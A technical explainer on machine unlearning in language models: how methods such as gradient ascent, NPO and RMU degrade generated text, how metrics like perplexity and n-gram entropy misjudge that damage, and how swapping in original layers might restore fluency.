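# Restoring Fluent Text After Machine Unlearning by Replacing Model Layers

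## What unlearning changes in a language model

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Developers of large language models may need it because European data protection law lets people ask for the deletion of their personal data, and authors have sued over copyrighted text. Some developers also want to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Retraining the model without the unwanted data would remove that influence, but it costs too much to repeat for every request. Researchers therefore adjust the weights of the finished model, usually with a short run of further training. This is much cheaper, but it often leaves the model unable to write normal text, at least on some subjects.

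### How a transformer layer works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that it comes next. Most such models are transformers: stacks of layers that share one design but have different weights. Llama-2-7B, a model that many unlearning experiments use, has 32 of them. At each position in the text the model carries a hidden state, a vector of several thousand numbers, which starts out representing the token alone. Each layer then adds two vectors to it, one from its attention part and one from its MLP part:

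h′ = h + Attention(h, earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

(Both parts first normalise their input, which the formulas leave out.)

Attention moves information between positions. The model computes a query, a key and a value vector at each position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys there and at all earlier positions, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted average of the value vectors, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the number of entries in each key. This lets a model answering a question about a person use a name that appeared many words earlier. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that processes each position separately.

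After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the hidden state into one score per vocabulary token, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Since the probabilities sum to one, lowering one token's probability raises the probability of others. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each layer was trained on the hidden states produced by the layers before it, so changing an early layer gives every later layer inputs unlike those it learned to process.

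### The standard for forgetting

The forget set consists of the examples whose influence or content should be removed. The retain set consists of examples of what the model should still know and do. An unlearning method turns the original model, with weights θ0, into the unlearned model, with weights θu. The unlearned model is judged against the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Exact unlearning would reproduce the retrained reference's behaviour, but every practical method for large models is approximate.

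An unlearned model can fail this standard by forgetting too little or too much. A retrained reference assigns the forgotten text no lower a probability than other text it was not trained on. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) test for both failures with a membership inference attack, which uses a model's loss on a passage to guess whether the passage was in its training data. They call it over-unlearning when the loss on forgotten text becomes abnormally large. A model that produces gibberish whenever a forgotten subject comes up therefore fails the standard, even if it reveals no facts.

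A model can also give the same answers whether unlearning has suppressed knowledge or erased it. Suppressed knowledge stays in the weights but no longer reaches the output, while erased knowledge can no longer be recovered from the weights. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) treats this difference as a central difficulty of evaluation, because suppressed knowledge can return when someone fine-tunes the model on other data.

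Most of the evidence comes from four unlearning benchmarks and one general exam:

- TOFU, by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, teaches a model 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors and then asks it to forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors.
- MUSE uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, and checks six properties, among them verbatim recall, privacy leakage and preserved utility.
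- WMDP tests hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry with multiple-choice questions, 3,668 of them in the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark*.
- RWKU, by Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, targets 200 famous people, supplies no forget or retain text, and also probes what the model can still recall about closely related subjects.
- MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects that researchers use to check general knowledge; *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still reports it as part of the RWKU protocol.

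The invented authors in TOFU appear in no other data, so anyone can build a stand-in for the retrained reference by fine-tuning the same base model on only the authors that are not to be forgotten. Doing the same for WMDP or RWKU would take far more compute, because the knowledge comes from pretraining on vast amounts of text. Researchers therefore rely on indirect signs of forgetting, such as accuracy near the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options.

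### Four methods and their losses

Gradient ascent, gradient difference, negative preference optimization (NPO) and representation misdirection (RMU) all date from 2024 or earlier. Newer methods have better reported results, but these four remain the usual baselines, and much of what researchers know about damaged text comes from them. In the formulas, x is a prompt, y is the answer in the data, p(y | x; θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to that answer, F is the forget set and R is the retain set.

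Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. Training lowers the prediction loss, −log p(y | x; θ). Gradient ascent raises it on the forget set, which amounts to minimising

L_GA = mean over F of log p(y | x; θ)

The logarithm has no lower limit as the probability approaches zero, so this loss has no minimum. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) analyze the consequence for a simple linear classifier in *Negative Preference Optimization*. The gradient is close to zero while the classifier is nearly certain of the correct label, but approaches a constant size as the label becomes improbable. Updates therefore don't shrink on examples the model has already forgotten, and the weights drift away from θ0 in proportion to the number of steps. The same weights produce all other text, so that text breaks down too. On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues saw utility fall quickly to zero and the output turn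 to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

Gradient difference adds an ordinary training term on the retain set:

L_GD = mean over F of log p(y | x; θ) − mean over R of log p(y | x; θ)

Maini and colleagues draw one random retain example for every forget example, which keeps the amount of computation proportional to the size of the forget set. The added term helps, but the ascent term is still unbounded, and the retain examples protect only text that resembles them. In the TOFU runs, utility dropped sharply, then recovered as forgetting weakened. On MUSE, *GROM* (2026), which introduces a newer method, reports retained-knowledge scores of 0.00 after gradient ascent and 0.13 after gradient difference.

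NPO borrows from preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It treats each forget answer as the worse one and supplies no better one. With r standing for the ratio p(y | x; θ) / p(y | x; θ0), the loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) × mean over F of log(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting that controls how soon the pressure eases. The gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, 2r^β / (1 + r^β), separately for each example. At the start r is 1 and so is the weight, which makes the first step identical to gradient ascent. Take β = 0.1, the value in the MUSE experiments. When an answer has become a thousand times less likely, the weight is still about two thirds. If each token of a thirty-token answer has become ten times less likely, r is 10⁻³⁰ and the weight is about 0.002, so that example hardly moves the model any more. In a logistic regression setting,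 Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights drift only logarithmically with the number of steps. Collapse slows down a great deal, but NPO can still damage text because it too only pushes probability away from the old answer. Lee and colleagues found that it removed memorised content well from a 7-billion-parameter model and caused a sharp drop in utility.

RMU works on hidden states instead of output probabilities. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, choose a layer ℓ, draw a random vector u of length one and keep it fixed. Training then minimises

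L_RMU = mean over F of ‖h_θ − c·u‖² + α × mean over R of ‖h_θ − h_θ0‖²

where h_θ is the hidden state at layer ℓ, averaged over tokens in the loss, c sets how far to push it and α how strongly to protect retained text. On hazardous text the hidden state moves towards a large meaningless vector, and on harmless text it stays where the original model had it. The method updates only layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ. All other layers remain exactly those of the original model.

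The damage from RMU arises in later layers. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) follows the misdirected hidden state through these layers and the unembedding matrix. It shows that, if this state equals c·u plus small noise, the token scores become partly random. The model then has little confidence in any token and produces wrong or nonsensical answers. RMU does much less damage outside the forget set than the other three methods. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, it lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 63.7 to 31.2 percent on the biology part of WMDP, but only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent on MMLU.

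### One question put to three models

*ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) prints several models' replies to the question "What is Isabella Marquez's email address?" Marquez is an invented person in a dataset that imitates private records. The sample answers here are adapted from those replies.

The original model outputs a complete sentence ending in isabella.marquez@futuramail.es. It has learned the address, so the correct next token ranks highest at each step.

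A well-unlearned model might reply that fans can reach her through the usual electronic channels, a fluent and relevant answer that contains no address. A retrained reference model might instead invent an email address, because it would have learned from other records what one looks like. Zhang and colleagues observed something similar in their best NPO models, which kept the template of an answer but filled in wrong facts. Both replies are acceptable as forgetting, though an invented address may be worse for a user who believes it.

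A damaged model writes "at" 128 times in a row. Xu and colleagues explain this with what they call the probability seesaw. When training lowers the probability of the token that begins the address, the probability of the next most likely token rises at first. That token can be dangerously close to the truth. One NPO model gave the correct address except for a single letter. Further training lowers the probability of that token too, and then of the next candidate, until the probability has shifted to tokens unrelated to the question. If "at" becomes the most likely token, the model adds it to the text it reads at the next step, and the same distorted scores make it likely again.

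The hidden states show at which layer this becomes visible. Xu and colleagues read off the most likely tokens from the hidden state after each layer. For a similar question about a mailing address, an NPO model still had "address" among these tokens before the 20th layer. After that, "at" became most likely and nothing related appeared. This shows where the problem appears, but not necessarily which weights cause it, since a late layer can also go wrong because of the input it gets from earlier layers.

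The damage can also spread beyond the forget set. Maini and colleagues saw models produce gibberish on all four of their test sets, including general world facts, after as few as two epochs (passes through the forget set). In other cases, the model seems to keep its general knowledge but lose its fluency. Human graders gave Xu and colleagues' gradient-ascent model 1.02 out of 5 for fluency, yet its MMLU accuracy had dropped by less than one percentage point.

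### Why the damage spreads

The matrices that produce Isabella Marquez's address also produce other people's addresses, the grammar of the surrounding sentence and everything else the model writes. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the tokens of an answer into factual tokens, which carry the information, and function tokens such as "is" and "the", which hold the sentence together. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the whole answer without separating the two types, so it trains the model against "is" and "the" along with the address.

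If that is right, a retain term should not only protect facts but also preserve fluency, because it keeps training the model on function tokens. A result from Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this. When they raised the weight of the retain term in NPO from 0 to 2, utility improved, and so did the match with the retrained reference on the forget set. At a weight of 5, the match got worse again. They conjecture that the retain term preserves sentence templates while NPO removes the specific facts, but they did not measure the two kinds of token separately.

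Damage also tends to be worst for knowledge close to the forget set. Maini and colleagues applied gradient difference to Llama-2-7B and measured answer accuracy on three test sets at increasing distance from the forgotten authors. Accuracy fell sharply for the other invented authors, fell less for real authors, and stayed about level for world facts. With RMU, accuracy on college biology held up, but it dropped steeply on introductory virology, the MMLU subject nearest to the forgotten biosecurity material. Jin and colleagues likewise report side effects on neighbouring knowledge about famous people. One explanation, offered for RMU and similar methods in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), is that related knowledge occupies overlapping directions in the hidden state, and that a perturbation which ignores those directions affects all of it.

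Shared weights alone do not explain output like "at at at", because ordinary fine-tuning also changes shared weights and usually leaves a model fluent. Ordinary fine-tuning specifies what the model should write, whereas raising the loss on an answer allows any other output, and most token sequences are nonsense. Singh and colleagues argue that gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU all move the model away from its old output on the forget set without defining a new one, and that the model then tends towards random tokens.

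Supplying a target helps only if the target is good. The table's figures come from Zare Zade and colleagues' test of forgetting 5 percent of the TOFU authors. All the unlearning methods in the table also train on the retain set. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Model | Utility | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.85 | 3.19 |
| Gradient difference | 29.25 | 3.89 |
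| NPO with retain term | 56.62 | 73.31 |
| Training on "I don't know" answers | 0.00 | 70.18 |
| Attention smoothing | 73.62 | 77.58 |

Gradient difference scores badly even on forgetting, probably largely because its output repeats endlessly and the forgetting score includes a term for token variety. Training on "I don't know" gives the model a definite target, but the model also gives that response to questions it should still answer. A utility score of 0.00 does not mean that the model has lost every ability, because the score is a harmonic mean and a single measure near zero can pull it down to that level.

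Zare Zade and colleagues propose attention smoothing, which flattens the original model's attention weights so that each position attends less selectively to earlier ones, then trains the model to imitate the flattened version on the forget set. Flattening made factual tokens much less likely and function tokens only somewhat less likely, so the target is vague about facts but still grammatical. The trained model's utility stayed close to the original's, which is good evidence that the lack of a target causes much of the damage in unlearning, although TOFU, with its short answers about invented people, is an easy test. Attention smoothing does not repair a model that an older method has already damaged.

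A direct way to repair such a model is to put selected layers of the original model back into it, which gives a hybrid model. The restored layers are meant to bring back fluent text while the layers left in place keep the forgotten material out. But the restored layers come from the model that could recite the address, so they may also carry the removed knowledge. After RMU, restoring the three altered layers would recreate the original model.

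## Measuring the damage to generated text

A layer swap is worth its risk only if the original layers could repair the damage to the model's text. An unlearned model may write broken text only when a prompt touches on the forgotten subject, or on every subject, or it may write fluently but lack skills and knowledge it should have kept. The evidence on telling these faults apart is indirect, because it comes from studies that measured unlearned models without replacing any layers.

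### Where the text breaks

In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) removed four topics from small models, one after another, including the Challenger disaster and the Salem witch trials. A judge model (a language model that grades another model's output) then labelled each answer to a forget question as gibberish or readable. The table gives the percentage of answers labelled gibberish next to MMLU accuracy. JensUn trains a model towards a short refusal, its successor JensUn++ uses a full-sentence refusal, and PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem.

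| Model | Gibberish, Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B | Gibberish, Ministral-3-3B | MMLU, Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4 | 58.0 | 0.2 | 65.3 |
| Gradient difference | 84.1 | 57.2 | 94.1 | 65.6 |
| PDU | 79.6 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 67.0 |
| JensUn | 77.2 | 58.9 | 73.2 | 64.1 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 58.2 | 12.8 | 66.0 |
| JensUn++ | 0.0 | 57.8 | 0.0 | 64.5 |

MMLU accuracy changed by less than two points in every case, so it does not reveal the damage to generated text. The test is multiple-choice, and the model only has to choose a letter, without writing a full sentence.

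A model can score well on the same exam and still write broken text on every subject. Peleg and colleagues also ran PDU on Qwen3.5-9B at several learning rates, which set the size of each training step. At the highest rate, MMLU accuracy was 78.8 percent, one point below the original model's, but a judge model gave the answers to ordinary instructions 4.0 on a scale where 50 means as good as the original. Conversely, one run of gradient difference on Ministral-3-3B scored 52.6 on that scale, but its accuracy on facts it should have kept fell from 58.5 to 40.5 percent.

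Accuracy on longer tasks does not always show whether a model has lost a skill or is producing broken text. When Zare Zade and colleagues removed knowledge of real people using gradient ascent with a retain term, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.5 to 27.1 percent, while MMLU accuracy dropped by only five points. Someone would have to read the GSM8K answers to tell whether the model became worse at arithmetic or its text broke down partway through the working.

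A harmless prompt can also cause broken text if it mentions something close to the forgotten subject. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, asked unlearned models what pigment makes plants green. A model treated with RMU answered correctly, but it wrote "This is a saaaa" when the question followed a harmless preface that mentioned biosecurity. In a larger test on Zephyr-7B, they placed a hazardous WMDP question before an ordinary MMLU question and scored only the second. The RMU model got 29.5 percent right and the original 55.9 percent, although they were less than two points apart on plain MMLU. Peleg and colleagues found that an RMU model reacted to every capitalised "Challenger", even in a question about the word's spelling, but not to "challenger" in lower case.

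A layer swap looks most promising for text that is broken everywhere. Grammar does not depend on the forgotten facts, so the original layers might restore it without restoring the facts, provided the two depend on different layers. Text that breaks only on forget prompts is harder to fix this way, because the original layers help to produce the forgotten answer and a swap could replace gibberish with what the model was meant to forget. Training towards a refusal is a more direct remedy for such text, as the zeros for JensUn++ suggest. A swap might also restore lost skills if they depend on layers that hold little of the forgotten material, which is less likely for skills close to the forgotten subject. These are all inferences from how layers work.

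### How the common measures mislead

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a fixed text. It is the exponential of the average prediction loss per token, so a perplexity of 2 is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. It can exaggerate damage, because a model that now assigns more probability to other wording gives the reference wording a low probability even if it still writes well. In *Between Suppression and Collapse*, Makovska and Fletcher (2026) used gradient ascent to stop TAIDE-Gemma, a 12-billion-parameter model, from endorsing a political narrative. Perplexity on reference answers from the retain set rose from about 1.9 to 220. Yet accuracy on a small part of MMLU fell by only 1.3 points, none of the 150 test answers counted as degraded, and the samples printed in the paper are fluent, though longer than the original model's.

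Perplexity can also hide damage, because the model reads the correct preceding words at every step and never has to continue from its own mistakes. Ling and colleagues tested their own method, which steers hidden states on forgotten text towards those of harmless text, using a closely related measure, the log-likelihood of the complete correct answer. On MMLU questions that followed a hazardous one, the log-likelihood averaged −11.00, almost the same as the original model's −10.99. But when the models wrote their own answers, the overlap with the correct answer fell from 27.9 to 21.0 percent after unlearning. Perplexity measured on the model's own output can miss damage too, since a model that keeps repeating "at" predicts the next "at" with near certainty and so gets a low perplexity.

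N-gram entropy measures variety. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. If f(g) is the share of a text's n-grams that are equal to g, then

H = −Σ f(g) log₂ f(g)

Peleg and colleagues use pairs and triples, in answers of up to 1,000 tokens. A low value exposes loops, but a high value does not mean that the text makes sense. Each text in this constructed example has nine words and therefore eight word pairs:

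| Text | Different pairs | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| at at at at at at at at at | 1 | 0 |
| fans can write to her and fans can call | 7 | 2.75 |
| address seven of lamp quickly Tuesday under swim green | 8 | 3 |

In the sensible sentence, "fans can" occurs twice, so H = 2/8 × log₂ 4 + 6 × 1/8 × log₂ 8 = 0.5 + 2.25 = 2.75. The nonsense has no repeated pairs, so it gets the maximum for eight pairs, log₂ 8 = 3. Because the maximum grows with the number of pairs, long answers also tend to get higher entropy than short ones.

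The same thing happens with real models. When Peleg and colleagues used RMU on Llama-3.2-3B at the highest learning rate they tried, the model's MMLU accuracy was 23.5 percent, no better than guessing, and the judge's rating was 3.6. Its entropy was 566, compared with 752 for the original model. A model unlearned with SimNPO, a variant of NPO, had a lower entropy of 517, even though its MMLU accuracy was 59.0 percent and its rating was 33.2.

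Repetition rate, the share of n-grams that repeat earlier ones, has a similar weakness. Varied nonsense and blank answers both score zero. "This is a saaaa" contains only one four-word sequence, so a test for repeated four-word sequences doesn't detect the repeated letters. Makovska and Fletcher therefore add checks for empty answers, loops of characters or brackets, and answers that are still unfinished at the length limit.

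A gibberish rate from a judge model comes closer to what a reader would notice. Peleg and colleagues' judge disagreed with human annotators on only 4 of 278 answers. But it checks only whether text is readable, so a readable answer that invents a scandal about a real singer passes. The researchers also stopped each answer after 50 tokens, so the rate misses any loop that starts later.

Answer fluency has the same limitation. *Less is More* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a fluency score for answers to TOFU forget questions, where higher values mean less gibberish. The original model scored 0.855. Gradient ascent, which led to blank or nonsensical answers, scored 0.285. NPO scored highest, at 0.949, even though it gave false answers in place of the forgotten facts. The paper's proposed method, which makes the model express uncertainty, scored 0.765.

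Judge models can also compare whole answers. Peleg and colleagues used this method to obtain the ratings in which 50 means parity. Across 100 instructions, a win over the original counts as one point and a tie as half a point. Swapping the order of the two answers led to conflicting verdicts in 55 percent of cases, excluding pairs that the judge called a tie both times. They therefore count a win only if the judge picks the same answer in both orders. This rule probably pulls scores towards 50, so a gap of two or three points means little. People also find the comparison hard. Excluding a few calibration items, the annotators were unanimous on 54 percent of these questions, compared with 96 percent of the gibberish questions.

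Scoring factual and function words separately could help distinguish forgetting from damaged grammar. Zare Zade and colleagues had GPT-4o label the tokens in TOFU answers as factual or function tokens, fed each question and its answer to the model, and averaged the loss over each type. In an unlearned model, a higher loss on factual tokens alone would suggest forgetting, and a higher loss on function tokens as well would suggest damaged grammar. They applied the method to models with flattened attention, so using it to diagnose broken models would extend their work. Like perplexity, the method has the weakness that the model is given the correct preceding tokens when it predicts each one. A model that now refuses politely may also have a high loss on function words because it would never write the answer being scored.

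### Trying an earlier checkpoint first

Damage tends to grow as unlearning proceeds, so stopping sooner may avoid it. Makovska and Fletcher examined this with LENS, an evaluation protocol for unlearning narratives rather than single facts. The two narratives were that NATO expansion forced Russia into war against Ukraine and that the United States exploits Taiwan and will abandon it. They collected answers in which four models of roughly 12 billion parameters endorsed a narrative, then trained the models away from those answers. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and a version of gradient ascent with extra retain terms. Training changed only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the frozen original weights. They saved a checkpoint, a copy of the trained weights, every 10 steps up to step 260.

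The test prompts have four levels. The first asks for the narrative directly, the second attributes it to commentators, the third asks for a comparison with a rival explanation, and the fourth replaces the countries with letters. To rank checkpoints on the first three levels, Makovska and Fletcher combine suppression and damage in one score, called Suppression-Collapse Efficiency (SCE). B is the number of answers that endorse the narrative before unlearning, A the number of usable answers that still do so afterwards, and D the number of degraded answers out of N:

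s = max(B − A, 0) / max(B, 1)

g = D / N

SCE = s(1 − g)²

In their example, 40 of 50 answers endorse the narrative before unlearning. Afterward, 10 usable answers still do and 5 answers are degraded, so s = 0.75, g = 0.1 and SCE is about 0.61. The squared factor, (1 − g)², is needed because broken answers also reduce A, which raises s. If 30 answers break and 16 of the other 20 still endorse the narrative, usable answers endorse it as often as before, yet s is 0.6. The squared factor lowers SCE to about 0.10.

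Early checkpoints often still reproduced the narratives, while later ones could suppress them mainly by producing repetitive or empty text. Checkpoints in between had lower endorsement, and most of their answers were still usable. On direct prompts about NATO, the selected checkpoints removed 74 percent of endorsements and degraded 14 percent of answers. On direct prompts about Taiwan, they removed 77 percent and degraded 3.5 percent. Suppression also extended to the comparison prompts, which the training had not used, reaching 70 percent for NATO and 58 percent for Taiwan.

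Anyone who has saved checkpoints should therefore test them before attempting a repair, since this takes only evaluation time. An earlier checkpoint moves every trained layer part of the way back towards the original model, whereas a swap moves a few layers all the way back. If no checkpoints exist, rerunning the unlearning more gently is a similar option. When Peleg and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 8 to 3 millionths for PDU on Llama-3.2-3B, the judge's rating rose from 17.7 to 39.9. However, the share of forget facts that at least one question could still draw out also rose, from 16 to 36 percent.

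Checkpoints need to be chosen carefully. Makovska and Fletcher selected each one on 15 answers and then tested it on 150. In one run with Gemma-12B in Simplified Chinese, 72 percent of the 150 answers were degraded. Some runs had no good checkpoint. With Qwen-14B in Traditional Chinese, the model endorsed the Taiwan narrative more often after every method than before. The labels were also noisy, since a human annotator confirmed only 74 percent of the direct answers that the automatic classifier marked as endorsements. SCE also does not account for retained text. The TAIDE-Gemma checkpoint whose perplexity rose to 220 had a perfect score of 1.00, while a Gemma-12B checkpoint with a perplexity of 1.7 scored 0.98 and is the safer choice.

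A fluent checkpoint may also have suppressed the material without erasing it. When the prompts named no countries, the models linked the NATO narrative to the real countries in 43 of 27,720 answers after unlearning and in none before. Such answers are rare, but they mean an earlier checkpoint needs the same tests for remaining knowledge as a repaired model.

### Natural forgetting in reasoning models

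Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before the final answer, so unlearning can damage the reasoning as well as the answer. In *GUARD*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish natural forgetting from degenerate suppression in these models. In natural forgetting, the model reasons coherently without disclosing the forgotten material, then declines to answer. In degenerate suppression, the material disappears because the output breaks down. Yan, Zhou and colleagues sort the failures they observed into invented facts, broken structure and collapsed language.

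Their Natural Forgetting Response Score (NFRS) begins with automatic checks. An output gets zero in any of these cases:

- The marker that ends the reasoning is missing.
- The reasoning has fewer than 20 tokens or the answer fewer than 2.
- More than 40 percent of its 4-grams are repeats.
- More than 10 percent of its characters are malformed.

A judge model rates the remaining outputs from 1 to 5 for natural reasoning and for the absence of invented facts. The score is the average of the two ratings divided by 5, so it is at most 1.

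Yan and colleagues compared methods on an 8-billion-parameter model that had to forget 1 percent of the authors in a reasoning version of TOFU. R²MU, which extends RMU to reasoning, had the best forgetting scores, 0.96 for answers and 0.94 for the chain of thought, but its NFRS was 0.02 and 95 percent of its 40 outputs failed the automatic checks. Gradient difference failed on 50 percent and gradient ascent on 23 percent. Gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original model never failed these checks, but its NFRS was 0.31 because it invented facts. GUARD, which trains the model on rewritten reasoning that ends in a refusal, scored 0.83 for forgetting answers, 0.63 for forgetting the chain of thought, and 0.92 on NFRS.

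The result for R²MU is solid because the automatic failures do not depend on a judge. The rest of NFRS deserves more caution. The original model scored 0.98 while disclosing nearly everything, so the score is meaningless without a leakage measure. The judge never receives the correct answer, so it is unclear how it distinguishes true statements about invented authors from false ones. NFRS also penalises invented details, although a retrained reference model might well produce them.

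### What to record before replacing a layer

A developer should run the original model, the unlearned model and, if one exists, a retrained reference on the same prompts with the same sampling settings, and keep every answer. Several runs with different random seeds show how much the scores vary by chance. The baseline should cover:

- Forget prompts, with the shares of answers that are blank, looping, otherwise unreadable, invented or refusals. The leakage rate should be given both for all answers and for readable answers only, because a repair that turns gibberish into sentences can expose leaks that the gibberish had hidden.
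- Harmless prompts that mention the forgotten subject or share its vocabulary, with accuracy and gibberish rate.
- Ordinary instructions that call for long answers, with repetition rate, n-gram entropy, gibberish rate and a judge's comparison in both orders.
- Skills, with one multiple-choice exam and one task that requires written working. A person should read a sample of the failures.
- Perplexity on retain text, to show drift that the written answers do not reveal and that further training might reverse.
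- Tests for remaining knowledge, so that any later rise can be traced to the restored layers.
- The same figures for earlier checkpoints, which are the cheapest alternative that a hybrid model has to beat.

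## Building a model from unlearned and original layers

After recording a baseline, a developer can build the hybrid in minutes without any training. No published study appears to have restored original layers to an unlearned language model and measured both fluency and forgetting. In *Not Every Change Is Necessary*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured both while moving unlearned models back towards the original, but they used constrained fine-tuning instead of swapping layers. The evidence for swapping layers is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from hybrids built for other purposes.

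### The procedure

The hybrid's weights, θh, follow from those of its two parents:

θh = θu + m(θ0 − θu)

Here m has one entry for each weight, and all the entries for a layer have the same value. The hybrid uses the original weight where m is 1, the unlearned weight where m is 0, and a mix of the two for values in between. If a weight was 0.80 in the original model and is 0.74 after unlearning, m = 0.5 gives 0.77. Setting m to 1 everywhere would restore fluency, but it would also return the original model with all its knowledge. Better fluency alone therefore does little to show that the method works.

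The replacement takes five steps:

1. Fix the donor. This should be the exact checkpoint from which the unlearning run started. Another release of the same model, such as the version before instruction tuning, would bring in differences that have nothing to do with unlearning. A donor that never saw the forgotten data would be safer, but few developers have one.
2. Check that the architectures match. Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Learning*, accept a pair of weight matrices only if their names and shapes agree. The two models also need the same tokens in the same order.
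3. Check the ancestry. Two models that different teams trained from scratch to the same design would pass a test of names and shapes, but their layers would not work together. Release records usually settle the question. If they don't, the weights can. When Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, compared unembedding matrices before and after unlearning, the cosine similarity was above 0.999, where 1 means that two sets of weights point in the same direction.
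4. Copy the chosen layers with all their parts, including biases and normalisation weights, and keep the number format. Leave everything else as it was after unlearning, including the token embeddings and the unembedding matrix.
5. Evaluate the hybrid on the prompts already used for its parents. To catch copying errors, first build the versions with m = 0 and m = 1 everywhere, whose output should match that of the unlearned and the original model.

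Only layers that unlearning changed are worth restoring. RMU changes three layers, which gives 2³ = 8 ways to set m for whole layers. Two of these are the unlearned and original models, which leaves six hybrids to test. If unlearning trained only LoRA adapters, removing a layer's adapter restores that layer exactly. The hybrid always has as many weights as each of the two models it combines and runs at the same speed.

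### Parts of layers and fractions

Restoring a whole layer keeps together attention and MLP parts that learned to work together, but restoring only one of them would leave more of the unlearning in place. Hong and colleagues came closest to testing this directly, and their results depend on the two stages of an MLP. The first stage turns the hidden state into a list of coefficients. The second holds one value vector for each coefficient and outputs the sum of these vectors, weighted by the coefficients. Many researchers think the value vectors store much of a model's factual knowledge.

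Hong and colleagues made LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B unlearn ten well-known concepts each, such as Harry Potter and the Olympic Games. They used gradient difference and direct preference optimization, the preference-tuning method from which NPO derives. Then they restored one ingredient at a time, in windows of five neighbouring layers, and asked ten questions about each concept. Their recovery score is

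1 − d_restored / d_unlearned

where d is the mean squared difference between a model's token scores and the original model's, over the next 30 tokens. A score of 0 means no recovery, and 1 means that the token scores match the original's.

| What they restored | Kind of restoration | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors, in any layers | Weights | Below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, middle and late layers | Activations | Above 0.3 and 0.4 |
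| Coefficients, last two or three layers | Activations | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | Activations | Above 0.9 at its peak |

Only the value vectors in this table are weights. The other rows restore activations, the numbers that the original model computed on the same prompt. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how a small part of a model develops during training, separates these operations. Copying activations inserts a finished result, whereas copying weights, as in a layer swap, makes the restored part compute a new result from what the rest of the model supplies.

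Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning left the stored facts almost untouched and mainly changed how the model retrieves them. Restoring value vectors alone would probably repair very little. It gave a recovery score near zero, and because that score compares all token scores, those for grammar as well as those for facts, the output moved towards the original in neither respect. The high scores for coefficients make the last layers a risky choice to restore, but they don't show that restoring those layers would bring the forgotten answers back, because the restored layers would calculate their coefficients from hidden states that unlearned layers had already altered. Hong and colleagues found that unlearning also changed the answers to unrelated questions, where a repair has to work, but they didn't test the restored models on those questions.

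A fractional m moves a weight only part of the way back. The simplest version uses the same fraction for the whole model, which amounts to a point on the straight line between θu and θ0. Shi and Wang (2025), in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, argue that straight-line changes to the weights are a poor way to unlearn, because they also affect data that the model should keep. For image classifiers, they use a curve instead:

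θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ0 + 2t(1 − t)θc + t²θu

The extra set of weights, θc, comes from training on both the retain and the forget set. Halfway along the curve, it makes up half of the mixture, so the result is more a newly trained model than a restored one. The experiments don't cover language models. For those, the straight line helped somewhat in the most thorough study of layer restoration, but restoring a few whole layers worked better.

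### Selective Layer Restoration

Post-training turns a pre-trained model into an assistant that follows instructions, but it often makes the answers repetitive. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and Soh, 2026) shows eight replies from a post-trained Llama model asked to name a US national park, and all eight are Yellowstone. The paper's method, Selective Layer Restoration, recovers the lost variety by replacing a range of layers with their pre-trained versions. The paper does not apply the method to unlearning.

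For a model with layers numbered 0 to N − 1, the hybrid M(i:j) takes layers i to j from the pre-trained model and all other layers from the post-trained one. In the hybrid formula, the post-trained model takes the place of the unlearned one, the pre-trained model is the donor, and m is 1 for layers i to j. Zhang, Wang and Soh look for the range that maximises diversity, D, while quality, Q, stays above a minimum:

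maximise D(M(i:j)) subject to Q(M(i:j)) ≥ q_min

Limiting the search to contiguous ranges makes it feasible. A model with 32 layers has 32 × 33 / 2 = 528 such ranges, but 2³², or about 4.3 billion, subsets of layers. (The paper gives the number of ranges as N(N − 1)/2, which would be 496 because it omits the 32 single layers that the paper's definition allows.) The search took about half an hour for Llama on one A100 graphics processor, or roughly 3.4 seconds per range, and testing every subset at that speed would take more than 400 years.

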